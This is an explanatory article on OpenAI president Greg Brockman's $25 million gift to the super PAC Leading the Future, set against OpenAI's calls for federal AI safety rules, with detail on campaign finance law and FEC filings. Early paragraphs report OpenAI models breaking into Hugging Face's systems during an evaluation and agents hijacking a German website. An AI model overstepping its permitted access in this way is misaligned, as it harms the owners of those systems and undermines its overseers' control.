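# Greg Brockman's support for federal AI safeguards and his $25 million donation to Leading the Future

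## What Reuters reported in October 2026

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that spends on US elections and opposes rules it thinks would slow artificial intelligence. During 2026 other OpenAI executives began asking Congress for binding safety rules, and in late September Brockman signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump. Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen (2026) reported these facts together in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, published on October 21, about two weeks before the midterm elections. Critics in her article doubt whether OpenAI's leaders really want the regulation they ask for, given Brockman's donation.

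Rozen reports that OpenAI executives are stepping up their calls for federal rules while Leading the Future, which Brockman helped fund, spends millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions. Brockman was one of six technology executives who signed Trump's accord for their companies, which commits the companies to work with independent auditors, among other things. Leading the Future opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is trying to influence at least 48 House and Senate races. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investor in OpenAI, gave the group a combined $50 million, more than the Brockmans gave.

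Brockman's personal spokesperson declined to comment on his donations. Leading the Future declined to comment on a September *New York Times* report that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give a further $25 million.

Brockman is a prominent figure at OpenAI, but Sam Altman runs the company as chief executive. According to *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), Brockman dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, became its chief technology officer, and left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, where he was chief technology officer before becoming president. In early September 2026 he was the public face of the launch of Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, and he debated with Thompson whether the company had taken security seriously enough.

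OpenAI had faced that question since July, when it acknowledged that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation by OpenAI. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quoted a technology executive who found it "extremely scary" that a leading AI company could lose control of a model in this way. By September there was also a complaint about OpenAI's candour. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring, and that company officials had known of it for weeks without telling the public.

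### What the headline claims and what the text documents

The headline describes Brockman himself as urging safeguards, but the text attributes the calls to "OpenAI executives". The calls on record from that summer and autumn come from two of his colleagues.

Altman visited Capitol Hill on July 29 and said he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) described this as a change of approach after the agents went rogue. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, used his post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to commit the company to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. A month later, Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*, reported that Altman considered the accord "much better than nothing" and thought more would be needed.

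Rozen quotes no comparable call from Brockman. The only thing she cites from him in 2026 is his signature on the accord, a promise about how OpenAI will behave. No law enforces that promise, and it does not ask Congress to bind anyone. Publicly signing up to safeguards could loosely be described as urging them, but the article does not support reading the headline to mean that Brockman has gone to lawmakers and asked for regulation. The only words it quotes from him are from a 2025 post on X, where he wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation".

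How much this matters depends on what one thinks a company's president is responsible for. If Lehane's post states OpenAI's policy, that policy is partly Brockman's too unless he dissents, and Rozen reports no dissent. On that view, the headline is imprecise about who spoke but roughly right about Brockman's position. Accusing Brockman personally of saying one thing and doing another would require a statement of his own that conflicts with the donation.

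"Funds" is also in the present tense, although the Brockmans' only publicly known gift dates from 2025, before any of these calls. Rozen's own first sentence is more careful and says "helped fund". Later news, if anything, suggests that the support is not continuing. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 1 that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) says that he "pulled" a $25 million donation out of the group, which sounds like a refund, but Rozen and Stan both describe a further sum that he did not pay. The present tense is still partly defensible, because Leading the Future raised its money for the 2026 elections and was still spending in October, so a gift from 2025 can pay for an advertisement shown in the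 last week of the campaign.

The phrase "opposes regulation" also leaves out important detail. Leading the Future objects to rules that "unduly" constrain or delay development, which leaves room for rules it would accept, and Curi notes that the group describes itself as a supporter of federal regulation. Whether its choice of candidates reflects that is a separate question. In July, Altman told Washington that he favoured legislation to slow AI development, yet Brockman, his company's president, had donated to a group that opposes undue delay. The two positions are compatible only if Leading the Future would not consider the slowdown Altman had in mind undue.

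### Super PACs, campaigns and nonprofits

Leading the Future is a network built around a super PAC. USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* describes a super PAC as a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against federal candidates, but may not give money to their campaigns or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled that limits on contributions to groups making only "independent expenditures" were unconstitutional. An independent expenditure is money spent on an advertisement or other message that openly asks voters to elect or defeat a named candidate, and that the candidate did not help plan.

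Contributions to a candidate's own campaign are much more tightly limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* gives the limit for the 2016 elections as $2,700 from one person to one candidate per election. The limit has risen since but remains in the thousands, so the Brockmans could not have given $25 million directly to a candidate. They could give it to a super PAC, which could then buy advertising to support that candidate, as long as the super PAC and the candidate did not plan it together.

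Rozen writes that Leading the Future "sent funds to" Julia Letlow, a Republican running for the Senate in Louisiana, and Amanda McKinney, a Republican running for Congress in Washington state. The phrase is slightly misleading because a super PAC may not give money to candidates. She most likely means that the group spent money to help them.

Super PACs must name their donors in reports to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law and publishes the reports. Rozen could therefore give a figure for Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The other kind of organization in the story, an advocacy nonprofit, may also accept gifts of any size, but it has to identify contributors to the commission only in some cases, when it pays for independent expenditures or for certain advertisements that mention candidates near an election. The names of its other donors stay confidential.

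Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, has used social media advertisements to ask Congress for a national AI standard. An advertisement about a law, with no candidate in it, normally falls outside those exceptions. So the $25 million is the Brockmans' publicly disclosed giving. Rozen reports no gift from them to the nonprofit, but the election commission's records would probably not show one.

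Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to such super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms, and lists Brockman among the donors. The center campaigns for stricter limits on election money and considers the whole system corrupting. The report's total also includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which has funded the opposing side in the debate over AI rules.

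### Why a "national framework" can mean more rules or fewer

Much of that argument concerns pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. On September 9, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for outside bodies to evaluate and audit AI systems. If Congress then passed a national safety standard and barred states from regulating AI safety themselves, California could no longer enforce those laws. If the national standard required audits at least as strict, every state would gain the protection and developers would lose little freedom. If it required less, developers would face lighter rules in California than before, though the law's sponsors could still truthfully call it a national framework.

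Rozen reports that Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky backed by Leading the Future, supports federal legislation to stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules. Read literally, that would override the two California laws, both of which OpenAI had endorsed. This is a fairly concrete conflict between the company's position and that of a candidate the group backs. The conflict is only partial, because OpenAI promised to support state legislation only until Congress acts, and a strong federal law that replaced the state ones might satisfy both the company and Barr. Rozen does not report what else Barr would want in such a law.

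### The charge and the answers to it

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that some industry leaders want to "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is", and that the same leaders created a super PAC with the "sole purpose" of fighting candidates who back regulation.

Blaettler opposes Leading the Future in the same elections. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described his group at its launch in June as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions, formed to counter the Silicon Valley money behind pro-AI candidates. By October, Curi reported, it was spending $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Blaettler's interest does not make him wrong, but parts of his quotation go further than the facts. "The same leaders" fits Brockman, who donated, but not Altman or Lehane, who made the calls and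 whom Rozen does not list among the contributors. "Sole purpose" is a claim about motive, which Leading the Future denies. The core of his charge is still correct, because an executive whose company asks for binding rules has financed a group that backs candidates wary of them.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which advocates AI regulation, makes a related criticism. In the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she argues that public fear of AI has made it untenable for technology chief executives to oppose every rule, and that their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's seat". On this account, OpenAI may sincerely want federal regulation, as long as it has a large part in designing it.

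Altman's requests before the Hugging Face incident lend some support to Kak's reading. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that he went to Washington in early June to seek more money for government testing of AI models and to argue against requiring developers to get government approval before a release. These views are compatible, but they show that "supports regulation" is too broad a description to settle much, since a testing program and a licensing system have very different effects on a company's release dates.

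Release dates matter more than usual because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public. The Campaign Legal Center puts each company's value at close to $1 trillion. Share prices depend on expected profits, and Rozen notes that federal requirements could reduce profits by slowing new models or forcing changes to how they perform. Owners therefore have a reason to want light rules, but after a summer of stories about runaway agents, they also have a reason to want investors to believe that the company takes safety seriously. Together, these incentives would produce roughly the behavior that Blaettler alleges.

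But an incentive is weak evidence of what any particular person intended. Anthropic faces the same kind of offering, so if share prices dictated political giving, the two companies' money should be on the same side. Anthropic has instead given at least $40 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal pre-emption, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called overriding the states "too blunt".

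The replies in Rozen's article mostly do not address the accusation. Jesse Hunt, the spokesperson for Leading the Future, did not address the Brockmans' donation. He said that the group seeks candidates who will advance "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". That description rejects the label "anti-regulation" but does not specify what the framework would require or whether it would override the states. OpenAI pointed to its blog post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. That does not explain why Brockman thought this group worth $25 million, and Brockman, through his spokesperson, had declined to comment.

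## The $25 million donation and what Leading the Future stands for

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on September 12, 2025. Both gifts appear in the group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August 15 to December 31, 2025, and was filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on January 30, 2026. The form lists OpenAI as Greg Brockman's employer and his occupation as president and co-founder. Committees have to ask anyone who gives more than $200 for these details, so the listing does not mean that OpenAI was the source of the money. For Anna Brockman, the form notes only that the committee had asked for the information.

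Brockman's support for Leading the Future was public before he donated the money. On August 26, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the group's launch in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, naming Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz as its leading backers.

### The Brockmans' share

Very few donors gave to the group's main committee. The table lists everything it took in through March 2026, based on its year-end FEC report and the next quarterly one.

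| Date | Source | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 22, 2025 | A16Z Capital Management, a company of Andreessen Horowitz | $25,000,000 |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12,500,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman | $12,500,000 |
| October to December 2025 | Bank interest | $210,579 |
| | Total to December 31, 2025 | $50,310,579 |
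| February 11, 2026 | A16Z Capital Management | $25,000,000 |
| January to March 2026 | Bank interest | $225,222 |
| | Total to March 31, 2026 | $75,535,802 |

The Brockmans had supplied 49.7% of the committee's receipts by the end of 2025. Their share fell to 33.1% over the next three months because Andreessen Horowitz contributed again while the Brockmans gave nothing more.

The share seems to have stayed at about a third for the rest of the campaign. The committee held $51.1 million at the end of March, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it ended June with $31.5 million after transferring $20 million. Those figures leave room for hardly any new gifts. In late November, *Leading the Future*, from the election-money tracker Citation Needed, still put the committee's fundraising at $75.1 million, equal to the table's contributions excluding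 interest.

Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee had received a little over half of that, and its sister super PACs had taken in less than $1 million from outside donors. More than $60 million of the announced total therefore does not appear in the super PACs' filings. Some of it may be undisclosed gifts to the affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, and some may be pledges that donors had not yet paid. If the network had actually received the full total, the Brockmans' $25 million was less than 18% of it.

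### What Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave

News reports differ on how much the firm and its two founders gave. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that each man gave $12.5 million, while Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports $25 million each. Rozen reports a combined $50 million from the two men and the firm. NOTUS, a Washington news site, listed the firm as a donor and also wrote that each founder "personally" gave $12.5 million, as though these were separate gifts.

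All of these figures describe the same two payments. A16Z Capital Management paid $25 million in August 2025 and another $25 million in February 2026. Next to each payment, the filing lists $12.5 million for Andreessen and $12.5 million for Horowitz, labeled "partnership attribution". These entries divide the company's payment between the two men and are not additional donations. The committee reported $50.1 million in contributions for 2025, which is the sum of the company's $25 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000. If Andreessen and Horowitz had also given $12.5 million each, the total would have been $75.1 million.

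So the firm and its founders had given a total of $25 million by the end of 2025, or $12.5 million per founder, and a total of $50 million from February 2026, or $25 million per founder. Bloomberg Government and Transformer were both right when they published, and Rozen's combined figure is right for October. Only the word "personally" is misleading, because the money came from the company.

This affects how much of the group's conduct can be attributed to Brockman. For about the first five months, he and his wife gave as much to the main committee as Andreessen Horowitz did. From February, the firm's share of the total was about two thirds. The further $25 million that the Brockmans reportedly pledged but did not pay would have made the contributions equal again.

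### The equal gift to MAGA Inc.

The Brockmans also gave $12.5 million each to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, according to the FEC records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor* (Field, 2026) dates these gifts to September 2025 as well, so the couple gave $50 million to two political groups in one month.

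MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The Brockmans gave nearly a quarter of that and were its largest donors in that period, ahead of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com with $20 million and the investor Konstantin Sokolov with $11 million. OpenAI's other leaders gave far less. Gizmodo found that Sam Altman's largest political contributions in 2025 were $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia, though he had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman's campaign.

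A gift to MAGA Inc. reveals less about a donor's views on AI than a gift to Leading the Future does, because MAGA Inc. backs Trump on every subject. But the Trump administration and Leading the Future wanted much the same AI policy. The Decoder notes that the administration had promised the industry looser rules and planned to regulate AI federally rather than leave it to the states. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote when Leading the Future launched that its positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who thought private companies should lead.

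The Decoder also suggests that large donors may hope for access to the administration. That is possible, though hard to test. Brockman signed Trump's accord a year later, but the six companies in it would have been obvious choices regardless of what their executives had donated.

### Brockman's stated reasons

Brockman has briefly explained his giving a few times, first in a post on X on August 25, 2025, just as the group launched. According to the summary in Blockchain News' *AI Policy for Improving Quality of Life*, he and Anna were supporting Leading the Future because they believe that AI can greatly improve life for people and animals, and that policy should aim to unlock those benefits through a balanced approach to regulation. The summary is brief and not in his own words, so its phrasing should not be given much weight.

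In the better-known post, also from 2025, Brockman wrote that being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation. The next sentence, which Rozen also quotes, is "It means being thoughtful." Brockman was evidently answering the charge that the donation made him an opponent of rules. But the post does not name a rule he would support, and almost anyone in the debate could agree with it, including people who want AI development to stop for several years.

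Brockman was more specific in an interview that *WIRED* published in February 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, he said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. He regards himself as an apolitical founder, and called getting the technology right and making it benefit everyone "the most important thing". Gizmodo's article is openly hostile to him and paraphrases his motive, but the polling it cites supports the worry. The Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and only 10% were more excited than concerned about it.

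If that was the reason, it explains why Brockman wanted to spend money on AI politics, but not why he chose Leading the Future. A person who thinks the public is souring on AI might pay to elect politicians who will resist public demand for restrictions, which is roughly what Leading the Future offers. The same person might equally conclude that the public wants evidence that the technology is under control, and pay for a campaign to provide it. The donation also fits poorly with a worry about public opinion, because the main committee spends its money on elections. Persuading the public about AI is more the job of Build American AI, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had ever given to it.

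None of these explanations mentions federal or state safety rules for the most capable models. They don't conflict with OpenAI's later request for such rules, but they give no sign that Brockman had them in mind when he donated.

### How the network is built

Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who come from opposite parties, run Leading the Future. Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when he was governor of New York. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and is chief executive of Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee. The group's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Transformer that Vlasto and Moffatt alone decide on candidates, policy and operations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the group.

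Vlasto is also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Leading the Future hoped to repeat its success. Andreessen Horowitz was also among Fairshake's largest donors. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. A few such campaigns give other politicians a reason to be careful, including many the industry never spends money against.

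The network copies Fairshake's division by party. Leading the Future's main committee collects large gifts and funds Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. According to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), an entry in its campaign finance tracker, the main committee sent each of them $5 million on December 15, 2025, and again on February 24, 2026. Axios reports that each received another $10 million in the second quarter. As of early June, the main committee had not bought any election advertisements in its own name.

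The two arms raised very little from outside the network. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and American Mission received $250,000 in outside money, according to Citation Needed. A voter who looks up Think Big's publicly disclosed donors will therefore mostly find Leading the Future, and must then look up that group's donors to find Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, joined the network late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows that the committee spent $2.5 million, all on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

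Nathan Leamer, executive director of the nonprofit Build American AI, told Transformer that Vlasto and Moffatt run Leading the Future, "which funds my crew". If he meant the main committee, its filings limit how much it can have given. Its year-end report for 2025 lists $10 million to the two party arms and only $500,000 in other payments of this kind, so Build American AI cannot have received $5 million from the committee that year, as one sentence in NOTUS could be read to mean. The committee reported another $3 million under the same heading in the first quarter of 2026. Leamer may well have meant the wider operation and its donors, whose gifts to the nonprofit are not public.

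### Is the group against regulation?

At its launch, Leading the Future described itself mainly by what it would oppose. In its press release, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China gain superiority in AI or make the technology's benefits harder to deliver. Vlasto and Moffatt said in a joint statement that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and build a "patchwork of regulation", meaning a different set of rules in each state. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) contains a longer version of the release, in which the group also mentions American leadership in the "governance" of AI and promises a "clear, high-level policy agenda" for Washington and the states.

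Someone can object to a patchwork of state rules and still want one strict set of rules, but the record of those who raise this objection makes people suspicious. Earlier in 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on states making their own AI rules, which the Senate then removed. The moratorium would have taken away state rules without supplying federal ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both favored it.

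Transformer reports that later in 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal pre-emption. This is the best evidence from Leading the Future's first year for calling it "anti-regulation", because state legislatures were the ones passing binding AI rules and the two groups wanted Congress to stop them.

The $10 million campaign is weaker evidence about what the Brockmans' gift paid for. From its founding to the end of March 2026, the main committee spent about $4.4 million on everything other than its transfers to Think Big and American Mission, including lawyers, consultants and insurance, so it cannot have paid for most of the campaign. The rest most likely came through Build American AI, from donors whose names are private. The campaign was still the work of the network that the Brockmans had chosen to support, and a donation to one part of a network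 frees up money for the others. But the most direct use of their $25 million was election advertising.

The group's positions shifted in 2026. On May 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the group was endorsing three Democratic members of Congress, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said that AI needs regulation. The endorsements are hard to reconcile with Blaettler's charge that the group exists only to fight such candidates. However, the three had cited privacy, security, jobs and the environment as their reasons, and a politician can want rules on all of those without wanting rules on how companies test their most advanced models.

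The endorsements of state laws are more relevant. On May 28, Build American AI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that puts safety obligations on AI developers. At about the same time, Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, although it had spent millions against that law's sponsor, Alex Bores. Both are state measures of the kind that the network had asked Congress to override the year before.

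These endorsements may reflect a real change of position or only a gesture. Transformer points out that Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill only after it had passed, so the support did not help it through the legislature. OpenAI had endorsed the bill shortly before, which suggests that the network was following a company close to one of its donors. The group also went on funding candidates who oppose strict rules, and that spending is a better guide to what it wants than its praise for a law it could no longer stop.

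On the other hand, the endorsements went against the known wishes of Leading the Future's biggest funder, Andreessen Horowitz. The American Innovators Network, another group the firm backs, opposed both the Illinois bill and the RAISE Act. If Leading the Future objected to every rule on principle, it could easily have stayed silent, since two thirds of its money came from a firm that had long argued against state AI laws. Transformer's explanation is that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz increasingly disagreed on regulation, and Leading the Future was trying to keep both content. That seems the most plausible reading, because it would explain why the group made friendlier statements about laws OpenAI supports but didn't change its spending on candidates.

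"Anti-regulation" is therefore too blunt a label for Leading the Future, at least from May 2026. Axios is more accurate in describing the group's backers as wanting "lighter regulation". The group's stated test is that rules must not "unduly constrain or delay" development, which could fit almost any position without examples of rules that pass. Two state laws now pass it, one with a reservation.

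### Which federal duties it has endorsed

Build American AI objected to the part of the Illinois bill that requires independent audits of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said that such audits "will be important, if implemented properly and professionally", but warned that they could otherwise become political or ineffective, because they might run through bureaucracies that know too little about AI.

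It is also the closest the network comes, in any of these statements, to accepting a specific duty that federal law might place on developers. Hunt's October call for a national framework included no specific duty, and the 2025 campaign for pre-emption was about which level of government should make the rules. Neither would commit candidates the group helps elect to vote for any obligation on AI companies.

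Leading the Future's support for the two state laws does not commit it to supporting the same duties in a federal law, though a group that accepts a duty in New York might seem to have little reason to refuse it in Washington. OpenAI has made a similar argument, suggesting that the New York and Illinois laws, with California's SB 53, could set the standard for a federal one. But Leading the Future could consistently praise New York's RAISE Act today and support a federal law next year that overrides it and requires less.

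This would matter most for OpenAI on audits. By September 2026, the company had endorsed two California laws on outside evaluation and auditing, while the network's nonprofit arm had publicly questioned requiring audits at all unless the auditors could be shown to be competent and free of politics.

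## OpenAI's statement that the donation was personal

On May 28, 2026, Gizmodo reported, Brockman responded to claims that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future by saying that the money came from him and his wife. OpenAI repeated this in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, shortly after employees had pressed its policy staff about the group. OpenAI also said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility" into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for it.

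Much of the argument about the post is about the word "personal", which can refer to whose money it was, who decides how the group spends it, or whose views other people take the gift to express. A donation can be personal in one sense but not the others. For example, a company's president could give his own money to a group that the company's chief lobbyist helped set up, and congressional staff could then treat the group as the company's voice. Campaign finance law mostly deals with whose money it is, while OpenAI's critics are mostly concerned with who controls the spending and whose views the gift is taken to express, so the two sides often argue about different questions.

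### Whose money it was

There is good evidence that OpenAI did not fund the $25 million donation. The group's filings name Greg and Anna Brockman as the donors, and FEC guidance explains that federal law forbids making a contribution in another person's name. If OpenAI had reimbursed the couple, the contribution would have been illegal and the filings would have concealed its source. The main critics of the post do not allege that this happened. A complaint about the network is before the FEC, but it concerns a different matter. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses the network's two party arms, Think Big and American Mission, of using shell companies to conceal whom they pay.

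OpenAI's denial in the post covers super PACs, candidates and campaigns, and adds that the company has no PAC funded by its employees. It does not cover advocacy nonprofits such as Build American AI, whose donors are confidential, though OpenAI had mostly addressed that omission elsewhere. CNN's Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane sent staff a memo about political giving in February 2026, the same week that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group favoring AI regulation. Lehane told CNN that OpenAI gave neither to political action committees nor to this kind of nonprofit because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. OpenAI's spokesperson later denied any gift to Build American AI.

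The main evidence against OpenAI's statement that the donation was personal comes from Nathan Leamer of Build American AI. On May 3 he told Transformer in a text message that "four separate entities" were funding him for the project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Asked later how he, Lehane and the group's two leaders divided the work, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. Jesse Hunt replied for Leading the Future that no super PAC or nonprofit in the network had ever received money from OpenAI.

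Leamer and Hunt cannot both be literally right. Leamer most likely wrote "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, since people in politics often refer to rich executives by their company's name. That fits the filings and Hunt's denial. It also fits the spokesperson's statement that the Brockmans never gave to Build American AI, if some of their money reached Leamer through Leading the Future. If OpenAI instead secretly paid the nonprofit, then Hunt and OpenAI's spokesperson both made false statements on the record, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public took a large risk to fund a network that already had plenty of money. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but a couple of text messages are weak evidence for it.

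The innocent explanation, that Leamer was speaking loosely, still does OpenAI some harm. It would mean that the head of the network's own nonprofit did not bother to distinguish Brockman's money from the company's less than a month before the post.

### What the law says about company and personal gifts

Most American companies could have made the donation themselves. Super PACs can accept corporate money, as Leading the Future did from Perplexity, but the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists federal contractors among those barred from contributing.

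The regulation, in eCFR's *Federal Contractors*, bars a company that sells to the federal government from contributing, "directly or indirectly", to a party, committee or federal candidate, or from promising to. The ban begins when the company starts negotiating for a contract or when the agency asks for proposals, whichever comes first, and lasts until the company finishes the work or the negotiations end. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2015, in *Wagner v. FEC*, as a way to stop companies from buying contracts with political money.

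The FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024) confirms that the ban does not stop a corporation's officers, employees and stockholders from contributing from their personal assets. Greg and Anna Brockman could therefore each lawfully give $12.5 million to Leading the Future, whatever OpenAI sold to the government.

At least some part of OpenAI is very probably a federal contractor. In June 2025, three months before the Brockmans' gifts, OpenAI announced a pilot project for the Defense Department under a contract worth up to $200 million. In September 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced a 27-month agreement that gives them ChatGPT models at half price from October 1.

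Whether a company may give to a super PAC can depend on which of its legal entities holds federal contracts. In 2012 the oil company Chevron gave $2.5 million to a super PAC while its subsidiary Chevron U.S.A. held federal contracts. In the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2014), the commission found no reason to believe that the super PAC had broken the law. It reasoned that a parent company may give if the contractor is a "separate and distinct legal entity" and the parent has enough revenue from other sources to cover the gift. Chevron and its subsidiary shared a street address and possibly a chief executive, but they were separately incorporated and managed, and most of their directors and officers did not overlap.

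OpenAI might be able to use the same exception. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* reports that a separate company, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, would carry out the defense work. That could be enough, depending on how independently the LLC operates and whether the parent holds any federal contract itself. The GSA announcement refers only to "OpenAI", so it does not establish whether the parent holds one. In the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen says the exception "essentially guts the law", since any business can put its contracts in one company and its donations in another.

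Contractors can also get around the ban by giving through nonprofits. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* described this method in connection with Anthropic, which had a similar defense contract. A contractor gives to an advocacy nonprofit, the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC reports only the nonprofit's name. The gift is illegal if the contractor earmarks the money for the super PAC, but Craig Holman of Public Citizen said that the FEC tends to overlook such gifts. Even for an open violation, the fine can be much smaller than the donation. The commission fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 donation to a super PAC. OpenAI's June post would therefore have been better if it had mentioned nonprofits as well as super PACs.

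The contractor rules give OpenAI a practical reason to stay out of super PACs, whatever it thinks of them, though Lehane's stated reason was control. They also make it legally important that the donation was personal, because the $25 million might well have been an illegal contribution if it had come from the company.

Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer who advises contractors, writes in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) that enforcement often depends on whether an executive's donation was personal "in substance as well as form". She adds that even modest coordination or use of company resources can lead to a finding against the company. Lehane has said that he advised Brockman on his political spending, but only "in a very general way". General advice from a colleague is very different from reimbursement, and Engel was warning clients about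 risk, not writing about OpenAI. The gift would become a serious legal problem only if there were evidence that the company helped to arrange or pay for it.

### Lehane's part in founding the group

OpenAI's claim that it "does not direct" Leading the Future is in the present tense, so it does not cover the best-documented link between the company and the group, which is in the past.

Brockman, Lehane and Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, took part in early conversations in 2025 about the need to shape policies friendly to the industry, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry. Transformer reports that Lehane then advised on creating the network, including the two party arms and Build American AI, and that people in AI policy believe he picked Vlasto as one of its leaders. Neither OpenAI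 nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. That is weak evidence, but the story is plausible because Lehane and Vlasto already knew each other's work. Lehane had helped set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Vlasto speaks for, as Lapowsky recounts in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the founders consulted Lehane when setting up the group and that he "has no current involvement". Lehane told *WIRED* that he had given the group no feedback since its launch and wanted to "let them be their own independent outside thing". He told the outlet WP Intelligence that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics".

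Even if all of this is true, the June post is misleading. Lehane, the executive in charge of OpenAI's politics, had helped create Leading the Future, but someone who read only the post would think the company's connection to the group was a donation by one executive. The post says that employees may donate or provide "advice" to political organizations in their personal capacities, which could cover Lehane, but it does not name him. The idea of a personal capacity is also much harder to apply to him than to an engineer, because advising on AI politics is his job. He took part in the early talks alongside the person who does the same job at Andreessen Horowitz.

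OpenAI's earlier denial is even weaker. In May, a spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to Leading the Future or Build American AI. That was true if Lehane was acting only for himself when he advised the founders, and false if he was acting for OpenAI. Few readers would have guessed that the denial depended on such a fine distinction. OpenAI did not repeat the phrase "any other support" in June.

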